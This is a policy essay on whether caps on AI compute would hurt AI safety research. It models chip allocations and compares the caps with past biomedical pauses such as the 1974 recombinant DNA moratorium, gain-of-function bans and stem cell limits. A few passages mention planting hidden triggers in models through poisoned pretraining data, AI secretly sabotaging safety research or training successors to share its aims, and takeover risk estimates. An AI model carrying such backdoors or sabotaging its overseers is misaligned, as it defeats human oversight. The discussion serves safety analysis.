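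Research published since 2023 partly supports Belrose's claim. A cap at GPT-4's level would probably have allowed Anthropic's work on the features of Claude 3 Sonnet and the discovery of emergent misalignment, since neither depended on a stronger model. But GPT-4 could not have worked as a safety researcher for days at a time, as Anthropic's agents did in 2026, or carried out an attack like the one OpenAI disclosed that July. Researchers needed later models to study those abilities directly.

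MIRI can agree that experiments on stronger models would be informative and still oppose building those models. It fears that a new model may be impossible to contain, so it thinks researchers should learn how to control one before anyone builds it. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, researchers would lose those experiments but keep the models that already exist. Anyone who thinks the next generation of models is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe will consider that loss too great.

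### One company under three caps

Whether a cap takes chips from safety researchers depends on the kind of cap. Suppose a company has 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and divides them as in Dean and Larsen's illustration, with 64 percent for capabilities R&D and 4 percent for other R&D. This total is realistic for a leading developer, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million at the end of 2025. If all the other R&D is safety research, safety researchers have 40,000 chips.

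| Limit | Company's chips | Share for safety | Chips for safety | Models available to study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 4% | 40,000 | Each new model |
| Chip-access limit that halves the company's chips | 500,000 | 4% | 20,000 | New models, but more slowly |
| R&D share cap, as in the illustration | 1,000,000 | 11% | 110,000 | New models, but more slowly |
| Training-run cap | 1,000,000 | 4% | 40,000 | Nothing newer that exceeds the cap |

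If a cap halves a company's chips, its safety researchers lose half of theirs only if the company keeps dividing chips in the same proportions. It could preserve all 40,000 safety chips by raising the safety share to 8 percent. It could also cut that share, because a company short of chips has to choose between safety research, paying customers and its next model. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly never got close to the chips it had been promised, which suggests that safety researchers can't count on getting priority. The critics are most clearly right that safety researchers lose compute when a cap limits access to chips.

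In Dean and Larsen's illustration of a cap, capabilities research gets a smaller share of the company's chips, and safety researchers get nearly three times as many chips as before. The ratio of capabilities chips to safety chips falls from 16 to 1 to less than 2 to 1. If the company gave all the chips freed from capabilities research to customers instead, safety researchers would still have their original 40,000. They would have 250,000 under the 25 percent minimum for safety compute that the AI Futures Project suggested in August.

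Others also describe slowing down as a transfer of resources. IFP would define pacing as moving compute and talent out of automated AI research once it becomes too risky, and into either spreading the benefits of existing AI or making further automation safer. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause in which a single company moves its capabilities staff to alignment and product work instead of firing them, and resumes training if the pause doesn't persuade others to follow. Safety research would gain experienced people as well as compute.

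A share cap can still take chips from safety researchers whose work also improves models. Belrose considers alignment and capabilities almost inseparable, and reinforcement learning from human feedback did make models both better behaved and more useful. Dean and Larsen would count a project that does both as capabilities research. In the example, it would then compete for 190,000 chips with other capabilities work, which used to have 640,000. The more safety projects also improve capabilities, the less safety researchers gain from the cap.

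A cap on the size of training runs leaves a company with all its chips, and may even free some that it would have used for a giant run. But researchers lose the chance to study stronger models, and how much they lose depends on the limit. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 models, while one of 10^24 would rule out anything close to today's leading models. The Miotti–Wasil treaty would also take away existing models above its limit.

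### Three researchers

Averages for a company don't show the large differences between projects, such as those of an academic with 64 H100s, an interpretability team inside the company, and a researcher who needs to train a large model with a deliberate flaw.

At the speed assumed earlier, the academic's chips take four and a half days to perform 10^22 operations and 15 months to perform 10^24. Even a ban at 10^24 FLOP would therefore stop almost nothing the academic could realistically attempt. The MIRI agreement's rules for runs below the ban would cause more trouble, because the academic would have to move the chips to a monitored facility and get approval for any run longer than four and a half days. Belrose predicted that safety research would come to depend on government permission and slow down as a result, and she might be right about this academic.

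An R&D share cap like California's wouldn't apply to a university, but a worldwide chip shortage would eventually affect one. Sixty-four H100s cost about $2 million in 2025. If chip prices doubled, a university lab with that many H100s and the same budget could replace only half of them when they wore out. Until then, its researchers could still run an open model with a trillion parameters, and they would benefit if companies released new models more slowly, because results from an old model would stay relevant for longer.

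Suppose the interpretability team has 2,000 of the company's 40,000 safety chips. Halving that would be a nuisance, but the remaining 1,000 could still repeat the training of Gemma Scope in two days. Under the share cap, the team would have 5,500 chips if it kept its proportion of the safety chips. A training-run cap might even suit the team. Researchers generally have to train new autoencoders for each new model, so with less frequent releases they would start over less often. They also have plenty left to do on existing models, whose features nobody has fully catalogued. However, the team would miss whatever appears only in more capable models.

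The researcher who needs a large flawed model has the strongest complaint. Suppose that the question is whether 250 malicious documents can still plant a hidden trigger in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. Fine-tuning a finished model won't answer it, because the documents have to be in the data from the beginning. A single run would take all the company's safety chips:

- 72 days with 40,000 chips;
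- 145 days with 20,000;
- 26 days with 110,000.

A ban at 10^24 FLOP would make the experiment illegal without an exemption. Under a share cap, an auditor might count the experiment as capabilities research, because the flawed model could be as capable as a commercial one. The company would have to give up some of its own research to make room for it.

Few known safety projects are nearly this large. Even without a cap, the researcher would have to persuade the company to hand over all its safety chips for ten weeks or lend some from its other work. Researchers can also study versions of many questions about flawed models with fewer chips, as Anthropic did in its test with a hidden objective. The premise that important safety research needs many chips is therefore true for this researcher and others who study pretraining at full scale, but they are a small part of the field.

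### Time against compute

Carlsmith argues that making each new level of AI safe takes time, and that developers will fail if they don't have enough of it. This remains true even if AIs do most of the safety research, because they also need time to run experiments and check the results. Delay should therefore be judged by how much researchers learn before AI becomes dangerous, rather than by how much they learn each month.

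A rough calculation can compare the two effects. Suppose AI would reach some dangerous level in 12 months without a cap. By Greenblatt's formula, with labour unchanged, halving the company's chips slows research to 0.5^0.45, or 73 percent, of its original pace, so AI would take 16 months to reach that level. Cutting capabilities R&D from 64 to 19 percent of compute slows research to 58 percent of its original pace, so AI would take 21 months.

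Gan's assumptions about the speed of safety research can be written as a formula, in which the first 0.5 stands for learning that needs no dedicated compute:

rate of learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety compute ÷ its old level)

Multiplying the rate by the number of months gives the total learned before the dangerous level, measured in months of research at the old rate:

| Limit | Months until the dangerous level | Safety compute over that time (chip-months) | Learning (months at the old rate) |
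|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 480,000 | 12 |
| Company's chips halved | 16 | 330,000 | 14 |
| R&D share cap, safety still at 4% | 21 | 830,000 | 21 |
| R&D share cap, safety at 11% | 21 | 2,300,000 | 28 |

On these assumptions, halving the chips gives safety researchers a third less compute in total, but they still learn slightly more because the extra months help all of their work, while having fewer chips hurts only part of it. The share cap helps them even if the company gives them nothing extra.

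The result for halved chips depends heavily on its assumptions. If learning were proportional to compute, researchers would learn only 8 months' worth before AI reached the dangerous level, a third less than without the cap, and the critics would be right. A competitor outside the cap could also reverse the result. If a rival reached the dangerous level after 12 months, the company with half its chips would have learned only 10 months' worth by then. A limit on chips that binds only careful developers could therefore leave safety research worse off. The formulas also leave out the quality of the models that researchers can study, so they can't measure the main drawback of a training-run cap.

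Losing chips will hold back safety research more as that research is automated. Carlsmith considers automated alignment research very important because human researchers are too scarce and slow. At $2 an hour each, the 20,000 chips lost in the example would cost $40,000 an hour to rent. That would pay for about 1,800 agents at the $22 an hour Anthropic's agents cost, far more than the number of safety researchers any company employs. Gan assumes that half of safety research today needs no compute, but that share will be much smaller if agents end up doing most of the research. However, the extra agents are useful only if someone can check their results, and checking takes time too.

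The length of the delay also matters. MIRI wants a halt that could last decades. Ten years with 20,000 chips would give the company's safety researchers 2.4 million chip-months, five times as many as they would have had in the original 12 months. Over a delay that long, the loss of chips hardly matters, and the remaining objection is that researchers would lack stronger models.

People also disagree about how much there is to gain from better safety research. In the discussion of her essay, Belrose put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at 1 to 2 percent, so even a perfect pause could reduce it by only one or two percentage points. Her main objection to an enforced global pause was that somebody would need enormous power to enforce it, which she thought would create a 30 to 40 percent chance of tyranny. Her second was the danger of a sudden jump in AI's abilities. She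 allowed that a pause might benefit alignment research on balance.

The AI Futures Project starts from a very different estimate. In an example with deliberately rough numbers, it puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent if companies go at full speed. It thinks regulation based on safety cases could lower this to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. Someone who accepts those figures will give up far more compute for extra time than someone who accepts Belrose's, even if the two agree about every chip in the tables above.

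### When extra time is worth most

Calero's critical window is based on the idea that a month of safety research may be worth more at some times than at others. Tom Davidson, a researcher who commented on a proposal for a pause, thought a pause would plausibly be ten times as useful once AI could help substantially with the problems the pause was meant to solve. Davidson would prefer an international pause in two years to one now.

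Alexander's plan applies the same reasoning to a world without a global agreement. Companies that take alignment seriously would build a joint lead over their nearest reckless rival. Just before superintelligence, they would stop and use that lead, perhaps two or six months, for alignment research with their most advanced AI. A cap that used up the lead earlier would leave them less time for research when it was most valuable. The available time could be short in any case, since the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely.

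If Davidson's factor of ten is right, a one-month pause late in the process is worth a ten-month pause now. Waiting would then be the better choice as long as the chance of getting a late pause was more than a tenth of the chance of getting an equally long early one. That condition should be easy to meet, but it might not hold. The AI Futures Project warns that a government that plans to wait might change its mind, or that AI might pass the dangerous point before everyone agrees that it is near. Davidson also concedes that arguing over when to pause could do harm if it made any pause less likely.

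Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares waiting to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes work more slowly than expected. Limits on R&D compute, like brakes, take time to work. Starting early would also give regulators practice and set a precedent.

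Lifland has a more basic disagreement with Alexander's plan. He doubts that an extra year or two of research, even sped up by AI, would be enough to make superintelligence safe with high confidence. He wants an immediate pause mainly as a step towards a longer, negotiated slowdown, so the pause could be worth more than the research done during it. His colleagues were less certain in August, when some thought aggressive pacing would clearly be good straight away and others thought it would make little difference or help only slightly.

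Calero expects safety research on models held at one level of ability to bring diminishing returns eventually, after which researchers would need somewhat stronger models to keep making progress. A long stop near the dangerous level would also give thieves more time to steal a model and criminals more time to misuse it. Both are reasons for the slowly rising cap that Calero prefers. That cap would address much of Belrose's concern about feedback loops, although somebody would have to decide when research on the current models was no longer producing useful results.

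Relying on very advanced AI for safety research also has a weakness that more compute can't fix. Researchers have had the least time to test the AI that could help them most, and it may be able to sabotage their work. The AI Futures Project worries especially about models secretly training their successors to share their aims. A waiting period would delay when models could do this, and researchers could use the time to test each new model before it helped build the next one.

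## Pauses on risky biomedical research

Biologists have faced the same question as AI safety researchers: does a halt to dangerous work also stop the work that protects people from the danger? Four restrictions since the 1970s offer some evidence:

| Start | Work affected | Who had to stop | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment | Everyone, voluntarily | Seven months, then new safety rules |
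| 2014 | Making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Researchers with US federal funding | Three years and two months |
| 2024 | Building mirror-image bacteria | Everyone, voluntarily | Until there is strong evidence that they would be safe |
| 2025 | Making any pathogen more dangerous | Researchers with US federal funding | Flagged projects still on hold in late July 2026 |

### Recombinant DNA

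Recombinant DNA combines pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s scientists learned to put it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to give a common gut bacterium DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. He postponed the experiment after colleagues warned that the bacteria might escape and infect people.

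In July 1974 Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, that asked researchers everywhere to pause certain experiments, though not the whole field, until somebody had assessed the hazards. Time's *Doomsday* lists these as experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

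Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as universally observed. It was easy to keep because few laboratories had mastered the technique, the signers included two of its inventors, and no company was selling anything that depended on it.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists from several countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the risk, for example by using weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the lab. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned this agreement into guidelines for its grant holders in June 1976. The guidelines banned the riskiest experiments and assigned the rest to four levels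 of laboratory security.

To find out whether the feared experiments were dangerous, researchers had to carry one out. Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe of the NIH put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria in a maximum-security laboratory, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its guidelines from 1978 onwards because of results like this and several years without an accident. By the early 1980s, most recombinant DNA work needed little more than ordinary laboratory precautions.

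In the meantime, the guidelines made some medical research harder. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to put the human insulin gene into bacteria took the work to a high-security British laboratory at Porton Down, because the guidelines required the strictest containment for human genes. The startup Genentech succeeded first, using a gene that its partners had assembled chemically and that was subject to looser rules.

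The guidelines are still in force, though much amended. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a replacement that would cover all biohazards, regardless of the technique researchers use, and reduce paperwork for low-risk work.

The 1974 moratorium, like the pause that some AI researchers want, was a short stop while experts wrote rules. Biologists could then return to almost the same experiments in better-protected laboratories, but a compute cap usually doesn't let developers exceed the limit by adding safeguards. A training run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP would break a limit of 10^27 FLOP however well the developer guarded the model, unless regulators granted an exception. Leading AI companies would also have far more money at stake than university biologists had in 1974.

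### Influenza, SARS and MERS

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen a new or stronger ability, such as spreading more easily between mammals. Two laboratories did this with H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more than 60 percent of the people known to have caught it. They wanted to learn which mutations health officials should watch for. Critics feared that the published details could help somebody make a weapon. *COVID-19 and the gain of function debates* recounts that flu researchers agreed in early 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, but that the pause lasted more than eight months.

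A longer pause followed a series of accidents at government laboratories. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) announced on 17 October 2014 that the government would stop new funding for certain experiments while it assessed their risks and benefits. The pause covered work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. The government also asked researchers who already had grants to stop. In its official announcement, the U.S. government (2014) acknowledged that gain-of-function studies help scientists prepare for new diseases and develop treatments.

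The NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might cover. According to guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the NIH wrote to the lead scientists and asked them to assess whether the pause applied to their experiments.

Researchers on MERS, a coronavirus disease that kills about a third of known patients, immediately objected to the pause. They planned to test vaccines and drugs on mice, but ordinary mice don't catch MERS, so they were adapting the virus to infect them. The pause covered this work because it made the virus more harmful to a mammal. GBH's *Scientists Fight for Superbug Research as U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) quotes Matthew Frieman, a MERS researcher at the University of Maryland, who thought the timing could hardly be worse because a dozen new cases had appeared in recent weeks.

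Flu researcher Stacey Schultz-Cherry said her stop-work order even included surveillance of flu viruses already in circulation. The pause exempted natural viruses unless a test was likely to strengthen them, so officials seem to have applied it more widely than its wording required.

Agency heads could let a project continue if it was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out that, because of the word "urgently", necessary work that could wait would not qualify. Francis Collins, then NIH director, said in December 2017 that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that the agency had since exempted ten, five on flu and five on MERS. The exempted MERS work included the attempts to develop infected mice.

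It is hard to say what the public lost from the other eleven projects. Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017) argued in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain-of-function research?* that the promised benefits of such work on flu had not yet appeared, while the risks remained. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, had called the pause "really excellent news" in Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*.

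HHS ended the pause in December 2017 and began to review proposals case by case. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that the new framework applied to experiments that would make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. It excluded pathogens found in nature, surveillance, and the fast-growing virus strains that manufacturers use to make vaccines. The boundaries for protective research were therefore clearer than in 2014, but it took three years to clarify them.

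An AI researcher who wants to train a large model with a hidden flaw would be in much the same position as the MERS researchers, because the experiment is meant to protect people but creates what the rule forbids. The AI researcher might have more trouble getting a waiver. The MERS researchers could point to people who were already ill, whereas much AI safety research prepares for disasters that haven't happened, so it would be hard to call any one experiment urgent.

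The comparison is less useful for judging a chip shortage. The funding pause did not affect a virologist's staff, equipment or other projects, whereas a limit on chip access could take resources from everything an AI safety group does, including work that nobody considers dangerous.

### The 2025 order

The current American restrictions began with *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 5 May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that universities had been preparing for a stricter review policy due to take effect the next day. The order instead gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace that policy, but the replacement took 441 days.

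In the meantime, agencies had to decide which projects to stop. NIH (2025) announced in June that it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern or countries with weak oversight, and suspend such research elsewhere.

The suspensions especially affected tuberculosis researchers. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among the more than 40 that the NIH had suspended by July. In a letter, the NIH flagged another 172 projects, on various subjects, for possible suspension. Twelve of the 22 tuberculosis projects fell under a clause about making a microbe resistant to treatment or harder to detect. According to the group, most used common techniques to find the genes that help tuberculosis bacteria survive antibiotics or evade the immune system, and some aimed to weaken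 the bacteria.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) protested on behalf of 40 organisations that the NIH had stopped experiments that tuberculosis researchers had done safely for more than 40 years, and had halted the development of new drugs and diagnostic tests. Both groups have an interest in keeping this research going, and neither estimated how long the suspensions would delay a drug. But tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so even a short delay to a good treatment would matter.

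NIH staff had judged some of these projects safe. The Washington Post reported that Matthew Memoli, the agency's principal deputy director, overruled them and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies to the list. The NIH defended this in a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, arguing that the White House order required a list of every project that could meet the definition and that staff should not have shortened it.

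Officials who fear missing a dangerous project will stop some harmless ones. Westover and Sheffield would accept the same kind of error when auditors decide what counts as capabilities research. The consequences would be milder than for the suspended tuberculosis project, which lost its federal funding, because a safety project misclassified under an R&D share cap could still go ahead if the company gave it some of the capped compute.

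The suspensions also affected a small part of American biomedical research. The NIH supports tens of thousands of grants at a time, so the suspended and flagged projects together made up less than 1 percent of them.

The July 2026 replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or more resistant to treatment, making a vaccine less effective, and recreating an extinct pathogen.

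Research that only might produce such an outcome has to pass two reviews:

1. A committee at the researcher's institution weighs the risks and benefits. If an agency is considering the project for funding, the committee and the researcher also plan changes to keep it clear of the banned outcomes.
2. A single federal review body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. A project that responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security can get a faster review, within 30 days.

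A researcher who may have done restricted research must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their current funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

The policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products or of defences against biological weapons. This protection is limited, because a study of how tuberculosis resists a drug may be years from any product, and a protective aim doesn't automatically exempt an experiment that produces a banned outcome. The policy's only guidance is that reviewers should weigh the benefit against the harm.

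NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept all flagged projects on hold until agencies had published their guidance and set up the review body. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the planned start and quoted the microbiologists' society, which expected the policy to hamper the response to future outbreaks.

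Lipsitch, who had supported the 2014 pause, was unsure about this one. He said that agencies could end up anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the government meant to discourage infectious disease research in general.

The policy allows purely computational research, even using software to design new pathogens, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. Anyone who then wants to create the pathogen with federal money has to comply with the rules. A compute cap restricts the calculation itself rather than what somebody later does with the result. A severe chip shortage could slow computer modelling of tuberculosis drugs, which the biomedical policy does not restrict.

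### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins and DNA almost entirely from one form of each component. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might do so in 10 to 30 years.

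In December 2024, 38 scientists called on the world not to try to create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Their article in Science, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid et al., 2024), came with a technical report of about 300 pages. Immune systems recognise many threats by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might evade much of the immunity of people, animals and plants. *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* (McCarty and Moorhouse) summarises the worst case, in which the bacteria spread around the world, kill people and drive vulnerable species to extinction. Some of the 38 scientists had spent years working towards mirror life themselves, according to an essay in Think Global Health.

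Adamala and colleagues oppose creating any mirror bacterium, even one that its designers expect to be unable to survive outside the laboratory. They would reconsider if strong evidence showed that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They don't want to stop research on mirror-image molecules, which could lead to better medicines. Researchers can also use these molecules to study how immune systems would react to mirror life, without making a living organism. Work on detection can continue too, and Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports on a possible way to detect mirror life, although no mirror life exists yet.

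The American government has since adopted part of the proposal. Its July 2026 policy lists the creation of mirror organisms among the outcomes that federal money may not support.

MIRI's position on superintelligence is much the same as these scientists' position on mirror life. But biologists know fairly well which step would turn a collection of mirror molecules into a living mirror organism, whereas AI development has no comparably clear threshold. Researchers can also study defenses against mirror bacteria without creating them, but some AI safety questions may be impossible to answer until somebody trains a more capable model.

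The incentives are also very different. NTI's *Risky Business* finds no practical benefit in mirror life, so scientists give up little by not pursuing it, but companies and governments expect enormous benefits from stronger AI.

It is harder to decide whether to restrict the steps toward mirror bacteria. A mirror-image ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, could make mirror proteins for new drugs but would also bring a mirror bacterium closer. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, describes scientists' debate about which steps to allow. Adamala and colleagues suggested that governments consider controls on some of the enabling technologies. Such controls would resemble a compute cap more than the ban on mirror bacteria does, because they would restrict a tool with legitimate uses to keep a dangerous project difficult.

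### Banning an experiment or limiting an input

All four restrictions are defined by an experiment or its result, whereas a compute cap limits something every AI project uses. The closest equivalent in biology would be a limit on the number of machines that make DNA, or on hours in high-security laboratories. Such a limit would slow vaccine research along with dangerous virology.

The American government has rules about one general input to biology, synthetic DNA, but it doesn't limit the total amount. A 2024 framework, which the 2025 order told officials to revise or replace, required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen their orders. A supplier can compare the requested sequence with the DNA of known pathogens, refuse suspicious orders and fill the rest. Chip sellers can't screen orders this way because an order doesn't show what the chips will compute.

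A ban on named experiments can end a protective project completely without affecting other laboratories, whereas a limit on chips does less damage to any one project but affects many more. The tuberculosis suspensions are therefore a good warning about rules that classify research by its content, such as an R&D share cap with a strict definition of capabilities research, or Article VIII of the MIRI agreement. They are poor evidence of how much safety researchers would lose from a general shortage of compute.

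A training-run cap has something in common with both pauses. It forbids a kind of experiment but defines that kind only by size, so a nervous official couldn't stretch it to cover a small project, the way officials did with tuberculosis research. The limit would also apply regardless of an experiment's purpose, so a safety experiment above it would need an explicit exemption.

A virologist barred from an experiment can sometimes answer the same question with a weakened virus or a harmless related one, much as Genentech avoided the strictest rules by assembling its gene chemically. If only the banned experiment would answer the question, even a smaller version of it is illegal. Under a compute cap, an AI safety researcher who loses nine-tenths of the available chips can often run a smaller version of the same experiment, though the result may not hold for larger models.

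## What long restrictions did to biomedical research

When a restriction lasts for years, researchers can estimate its effects by counting scientific papers. The best-studied example is the limit on American federal funding for embryonic stem cell research. Rules on dangerous pathogens, psychedelic drugs and streptococcal vaccines lasted much longer, but the evidence about their effects is weaker.

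### Embryonic stem cells

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated human ones in 1998, by a method that destroys embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research only on existing cell lines, which are populations of cells that keep multiplying in the laboratory. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money, but those who also had federal grants had to do that work in a separate laboratory. President Obama lifted the limits in March 2009.

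Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much American scientists would have published without the policy. They took 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells and counted the later papers that cited them. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, another breakthrough that American scientists pioneered in 1998 but that the policy didn't affect. The comparison works roughly like this:

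relative US output = (US ÷ foreign stem cell papers) ÷ (US ÷ foreign RNA interference papers)

If this figure fell from 1 to 0.6 after the policy began, American stem cell output would be 40 percent below its expected level. The actual shortfall was 35 to 40 percent overall. It reached 59 percent in 2002 and 2003, averaged 29 percent from 2004 to 2007, and was no longer statistically detectable by 2007.

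Output had already fallen by about half in 2001, too early for a policy announced that August to explain much of the drop. Furman and colleagues point to the uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration held up grant applications. A compute cap might also affect research before the cap begins, if companies put off long projects until they know the limit.

Output fell more at less prestigious American institutions, by about 46 percent compared with 33 percent at the top 25 universities. The top universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while the others recovered only partly. Rich universities could replace federal money. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Working with foreign scientists also helped. American and foreign scientists wrote fewer joint papers in 2001, but not in later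 years.

In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) examined 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010 and found no significant effect on total American output. They saw an early lag, but the whole world published only 42 such papers in the five years after Thomson's discovery, so even a steep early fall would hardly change the total. The two studies agree that American research recovered, but differ on how far behind it still was in the middle of the decade.

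The policy had more effect on the work it targeted, making new cell lines. According to Vakili and colleagues, *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (Moon and Cho, 2014) found that American scientists' output of this work fell by about 6 percent relative to their stem cell research as a whole. Scientists in countries with looser rules did more of this work, often with American partners. Research also moved within the United States. State governments provided $250 million in 2007, and publications grew in the states that funded research early and declined in those that never did.

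Countries that restricted the research itself did much worse than the United States. Vakili and colleagues compared each group's share of the world's papers:

| Countries | Embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference, 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| 34 countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| 10 countries with restrictive rules or norms | 11% | 28% | 25% |

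The restrictive group included Germany, Japan, France and Italy. Public attitudes in these countries may explain part of the gap, but the gap suggests that a limit on one source of money is much easier to get around than a limit on the work itself. A compute cap would be closer to a limit on the work, because it would apply even to research that a company funds itself. Research could still move to countries without a cap if they had enough chips, much as Chinese companies rented chips abroad under American export controls.

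The stem cell researchers also took longer to recover than some compute caps are expected to last or to delay AI. The worst of the shortfall lasted three years, while the AI Futures Project estimates that a 15 percent R&D share cap would delay an intelligence explosion by about one year. Safety researchers who had to find new funders or foreign partners might still be looking when the extra time ran out.

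### Dangerous pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with ties to white supremacists, pretended to run a laboratory and ordered plague bacteria by post. No law stopped a private citizen from owning them. The government then began to regulate transfers of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins (Morse 2015, *Pathogen Security*). After somebody posted anthrax spores to several Americans in 2001, new laws required any laboratory that held a listed pathogen to register, keep detailed records and admit only people who had passed a government security check.

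A 2010 study by Dias and colleagues looked for side effects on research into anthrax and Ebola. The number of papers went up after 2002, because the government was also spending far more on the field. But each million dollars produced fewer papers. Morse gives these averages, with a bacterium that wasn't on the list for comparison:

| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
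|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (unlisted) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

If research on listed agents would otherwise have become more expensive at the same rate as *Klebsiella* research, the remaining increase is nearly fourfold for anthrax (5.7 ÷ 1.5) and about 1.5-fold for Ebola. Discover's *Study: Patriot Act Made Anthrax Research 5-6x More Expensive* repeats a report that the comparison figures did not change, which would make the whole increase look like an effect of the rules.

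Even the smaller estimates of the rules' effect are probably too high. Morse notes that the study didn't allow for changes in the type of research, the price of laboratory animals or the cost of animal studies in high-security laboratories. Universities were also charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. And when funding rises quickly, some of the money hasn't had time to produce papers. Morse co-chaired the committee that designed the original rules and so is not neutral, but the objections are reasonable.

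Scientists did describe delays. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant (*Biosecurity laws hobble research*) that some researchers thought the paperwork had doubled the time their work took, and that they were spending research money on guards and security cameras. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said that she got clearance for a top-security laboratory in about a month in 1998, but that new staff now waited six to nine months just to enter the less secure laboratory where they trained for it. Her team had also waited nine months for a German laboratory to send a virus that had killed an American soldier.

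Much of this work was meant to protect people, so the rules slowed research on defences to keep pathogens away from criminals. It is hard to say whether the added security justified the slower research. Laboratories reported no thefts from 2004 to 2010, but nobody knows how many there would have been without the rules. *Opportunity Cost Case Studies BSAT Regulations and DURC Policies* (2018) found little or no quantitative data on indirect losses, such as scientists who left the field. Most of the scientists affected seem to have accepted regulation in principle, since 93 percent of investigators in one survey agreed that the government should regulate these pathogens.

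Dias and colleagues found that many newcomers to the field did leave. Collaboration with foreign scientists declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. The team had expected research to become concentrated in a few institutions, but it spread to more, probably because there was so much new funding.

Under the MIRI agreement, safety researchers with many chips would face similar burdens, such as registering their facilities and getting inspectors to approve each large run. The pathogen rules suggest that a field can grow under such conditions if its funding grows faster than its costs. An R&D share cap could provide similar growth by freeing chips for safety research, but a chip shortage would leave researchers with less compute as well as the extra paperwork.

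There is no sign that the lost efficiency came back, although nobody seems to have repeated the measurement. The list and its controls were still in force in April 2026, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*.

### Psychedelics and cannabis

United Nations treaties of 1961 and 1971 put cannabis and psychedelics such as LSD and psilocybin (the active ingredient of magic mushrooms) under very strict controls. Since 1970, American law has kept them in Schedule I, its strictest category, which is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Scientists need government permission to study them.

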